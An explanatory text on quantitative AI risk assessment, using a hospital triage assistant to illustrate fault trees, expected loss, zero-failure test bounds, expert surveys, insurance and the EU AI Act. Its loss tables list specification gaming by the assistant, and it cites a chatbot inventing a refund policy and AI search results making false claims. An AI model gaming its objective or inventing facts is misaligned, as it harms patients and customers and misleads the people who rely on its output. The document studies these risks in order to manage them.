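A record mix-up harms a patient only if several things go wrong together, but FMEA normally considers one failure at a time. A fault tree starts with the harm and works backwards to the combinations of events that could cause it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that both methods are in IEC 31010, an international standard on risk assessment techniques.

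Suppose the harm is that a patient gets the wrong priority because of someone else's measurements. For this to happen, a member of staff must open the wrong record, the software must fail to warn them, and the nurse must miss the error. If staff open the wrong record 1,600 times a year, the warning fails half the time and the nurse misses 5% of mix-ups, then:

1,600 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 40 patients a year

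The hospital can also use the tree to compare remedies. A warning that failed only 10% of the time would cut the number of patients to eight. When any one of several events is enough to cause the harm, the analyst adds their probabilities instead, which is a good approximation if the probabilities are small.

Multiplying the two failure rates is valid only if the failures are independent. They may not be, because the software may fail to warn about mix-ups between patients with similar ages and symptoms, and the nurse may find the same mix-ups hard to spot. The nurse misses 80 of the 1,600 mix-ups, so between 0 and 80 patients get the wrong priority, depending on how many of those 80 the software also misses. The hospital can't narrow that range unless it knows how the two failures are related.

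*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for assessing AI systems, includes bounds for such cases. Pan and colleagues warn that agents built on the same model often fail together. A hospital that replaced its nurse with a second AI should therefore be especially careful about multiplying failure probabilities.

Fault trees also cover only the combinations of events that somebody thought of. They are of little help with accidents in which nothing breaks, which are the kind STPA is designed to find.

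### Expected loss

Expected loss uses quantities where FMEA uses ranks. Srivastava splits it into three parts:

expected loss = probability of failure × probability that the failure causes harm × average severity of the harm

The hospital needs separate evidence for each part of the risk. It needs tests of the assistant to estimate how often it fails, planted errors to estimate how many the nurse misses, and patient records to estimate how much harm a missed error does. The second estimate depends on the safeguards.

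In the table below, the hospital values a death at £2 million. The worst plausible event involves one death for group bias, two for record mix-ups and three for specification gaming. For distribution shift it involves 20 deaths, which could happen if the assistant treats a new infection as routine. The average harm excludes these events.

| Failure mode | Errors a year | Caught by nurse | Errors that reach patients | Average harm | Expected loss a year | Worst plausible event |
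|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group bias | 2,000 | 10% | 1,800 | £100 | £180,000 | £2 million |
| Record mix-ups | 800 | 95% | 40 | £2,000 | £80,000 | £4 million |
| Specification gaming | 400 | 50% | 200 | £1,500 | £300,000 | £6 million |
| Distribution shift | 50 | 40% | 30 | £5,000 | £150,000 | £40 million |

Group bias causes the most errors, specification gaming has the highest expected loss, and distribution shift has the most severe worst case, although it is the rarest of the four failures.

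Now suppose the hospital is short of nurses. Its managers notice that nurses correct only about 1.2% of the assistant's suggestions, so they end the review.

| Failure mode | Expected loss with review | Expected loss without review |
|---|---|---|
| Record mix-ups | £80,000 (fourth) | £1,600,000 (first) |
| Specification gaming | £300,000 (first) | £600,000 (second) |
| Distribution shift | £150,000 (third) | £250,000 (third) |
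| Group bias | £180,000 (second) | £200,000 (fourth) |

Ending the nurses' review raises the total expected loss from £710,000 to £2.65 million, although the assistant is the same. Record mix-ups had looked like the least important problem only because a nurse could see that the patient did not match the record. The loss from group bias hardly changes, because nurses rarely noticed the bias anyway. A low expected loss can therefore mean either that a failure is fairly harmless or that a safeguard is working well.

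The ranking also depends on how much the hospital values avoiding each harm. If it valued the longer wait at £200 instead of £100, group bias would cost £360,000 a year and rank first while the nurses were still reviewing. Some people would reject the calculation because it treats harm that always falls on the same group the same as harm that falls on people at random.

Srivastava similarly does not convert harms such as discrimination into money to add them to financial losses. If a harm is prohibited outright, no benefit to the organisation can make up for it. This keeps unequal treatment from being hidden in a total, but a manager with one budget still has to decide what to fix first. The method is new, and nobody has yet tested whether it leads to better decisions.

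### Failures too rare to count

A hospital can't calculate an expected loss without a failure rate, and a test may find no failures at all. That doesn't mean the rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If the hospital tests the assistant on 300 emergencies and it misses none, the hospital can claim only that the assistant misses fewer than 1% of emergencies. With 5,000 emergencies a year, that could still mean almost 50 missed cases. By the same calculation, it takes about 3,000 runs without a failure to show a 99.9% success rate. *ANI-Gamut* (2026) uses this calculation to plan tests of whether AI agents cause damage, and concludes that it needs a few hundred runs per set-up to claim a damage rate below 1%.

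The rule also assumes that the test cases resemble real ones. If the hospital tested the AI on three hundred versions of the same heart attack, it would learn very little about how the AI handles strokes.

A test with no failures is much better evidence about common harms than about rare ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates this for a test of 520 harmful requests, the size of the public test set AdvBench. Suppose someone thinks a model is equally likely to have a harm rate of 1% or 0.5%. If the model passes all 520 trials, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers the probability of the higher rate only to about 44%.

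A well-chosen test can help more than a larger one. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a test provokes harm from an unsafe system 90% of the time and from a safe one 10%. Passing it once is as informative as passing about 4,400 ordinary prompts, where the rarer pair of rates applies. The hospital might therefore learn more from a few records of past outbreaks than from thousands of ordinary patients.

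Testing alone can't come close to showing that a system meets the standard for airliners of about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) calculate in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that a billion hours of testing would take about 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once. By the rule above, showing that a system meets the standard with 95% confidence would take three times as long.

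Aircraft engineers get around this by studying the design until they have good reason to believe it contains few or no faults. If they are already 95% confident that there are none, n hours of testing without failure can justify confidence in about 10n more. A small fleet can then begin flying, and its record supports using a larger one.

Bloomfield and Rushby think this approach is currently infeasible for machine learning because nobody understands the inner workings of these systems well enough. They recommend surrounding AI with simpler safeguards that engineers can check thoroughly. In the triage example, a fixed rule could mark every patient with dangerously low blood oxygen as urgent, whatever the assistant suggests. The rule would be easy to verify but would protect only against dangers its designers had thought of.

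### When a few losses outweigh the rest

Losses are heavy-tailed when a few extreme events account for most of the total. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) reports evidence of this pattern in data breaches and ransomware, although there are too few very large cyber disasters to test properly whether their losses follow it too. Pan and colleagues say heavy-tailed losses are also common with AI agents, since most of the agents' failures are harmless but some are catastrophic.

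The expected loss from distribution shift in the triage example was £150,000 a year, without the £40 million outbreak. If such an outbreak happens once a century, it adds £400,000 a year, and distribution shift moves from third place to first. If it happens once in a thousand years, it adds only £40,000, and distribution shift comes second, just ahead of group bias. (This leaves out the other failures' worst events, which would also add something.)

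The hospital can't tell from ten years of records which rate is right. It would have a 90% chance of seeing no outbreak in that time at the higher rate, and a 99% chance at the lower one. Most hospitals that relied on their own records would therefore underestimate the risk. A hospital that had one outbreak in ten years would estimate the cost at £4 million a year, which is ten times too high even if the higher rate is right.

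Even a correct average can be misleading. A hospital could budget for a loss of £550,000 every year, but a single loss of £40 million might close it. The hospital therefore needs to consider the size of the worst losses separately from the average, as Srivastava recommends.

### What experts fear most

If nobody can measure a failure rate, researchers can ask experts instead. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds. They can read each other's answers and reasons and then revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study from late 2025, in which 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years.

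The experts divided their probability for each risk in their field among five levels of harm. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to society. Their average estimates gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching this level if organisations and governments carried on as before. The highest estimates were 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With practical, cost-effective countermeasures, both fell to 12%, and the estimate for AI misalignment fell by eight percentage points to 9%.

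Saeri and colleagues stress that these figures are beliefs, not measured frequencies. The order of the top risks means little, since the five most severe scored between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5. The scale treats a million deaths and a loss of $100 billion as equally bad, which implies a value of only $100,000 per life. The researchers acknowledge that small changes to the scale could move some risks across the 10% threshold. Forecasting tournaments with much stricter definitions of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

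The ranking also depended on what the experts were asked. Overreliance and unsafe use, which includes automation bias, ranked 20th by severity but eighth when experts chose the three risks that worried them most. One possible reason is that experts rated severity only in their own fields but could choose any risk as a top concern.

Most of the risks at the top of the list involve misuse, competition or the concentration of power, which a hospital can do little about. The ratings by industry are more useful to it, since they include the experts' judgment that health care is highly vulnerable to discrimination, overreliance and loss of privacy. These ratings could help the hospital decide what to investigate, but they can't show whether group bias or record mix-ups do more harm in its own emergency department.

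### What insurers can and can't price

Insurers have a stronger reason than survey respondents to estimate risks accurately, because they lose money if they underestimate one. A premium has to cover the expected loss plus a margin for unusually large claims. If insurers priced each risk of AI systems separately, their premiums would give a rough ranking of those risks.

Most of those prices don't exist yet. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in "silent" cover as of March 2026, meaning that older policies may cover losses from AI although nobody considered AI when setting the premium. Some insurers have started to exclude AI from these policies, which limits their losses but leaves their customers without cover.

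The report also estimates that AI incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% from 2023 to 2025, because each year its index of incidents doubled while its index of use grew four-and-a-half-fold. But the largest losses seem to be growing. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline had to honour it. In 2025, the solar company Wolf River Electric was suing Google, alleging that false statements in Google's AI search results had made it lose contracts worth tens of millions of dollars.

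Trout and colleagues warn that the data are noisy and that the indices combine very different things. Several of them work for insurers or for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit from a larger market for AI insurance.

Insurers normally base prices on past claims, but these soon become outdated when the length of tasks that agents can complete doubles about every four months. Trout and colleagues propose basing prices instead on each system's test results, its safeguards and how much the customer uses it. They would add a charge for losses that could hit many customers at once, since three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. If 1,000 hospitals used the same triage assistant, one flaw could lead to claims from all of them, even if each hospital's expected loss was small.

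Insurers can sometimes price a risk with little data. Trout and colleagues point out that insurers priced nuclear power remarkably accurately in the 1970s with very little experience of accidents. But even an accurate premium reflects only the losses that people claim for. Patients who wait longer because they need an interpreter may never find out why, so group bias could add almost nothing to the hospital's premium.

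### What rules and standards ask for

The main AI risk standards let organisations choose how to compare their risks. NIST's voluntary framework covers governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. ISO/IEC 42001 describes an AI management system that an organisation can have certified. Srivastava argues that such standards set out what an organisation should achieve but not how to use test results to decide whether to deploy. In US banking, the guidance on model risk issued in April 2026 does not cover generative AI or AI agents.

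The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classifies emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. Article 27 requires public bodies to assess such a system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. They must describe how they will use it, whom it could harm and how, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong. Article 27 does not require a failure rate or a ranking, so a hospital could complete the assessment without finding out that record mix-ups depend almost entirely on the nurse.

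Srivastava would require the hospital to record which safeguards each piece of evidence depends on and when that evidence expires. If managers then ended the nurses' review, the estimates that relied on it would lapse immediately, while tests of the assistant alone would remain valid. The hospital would have to reassess record mix-ups before ending the review, while the expected loss was still £80,000 a year.
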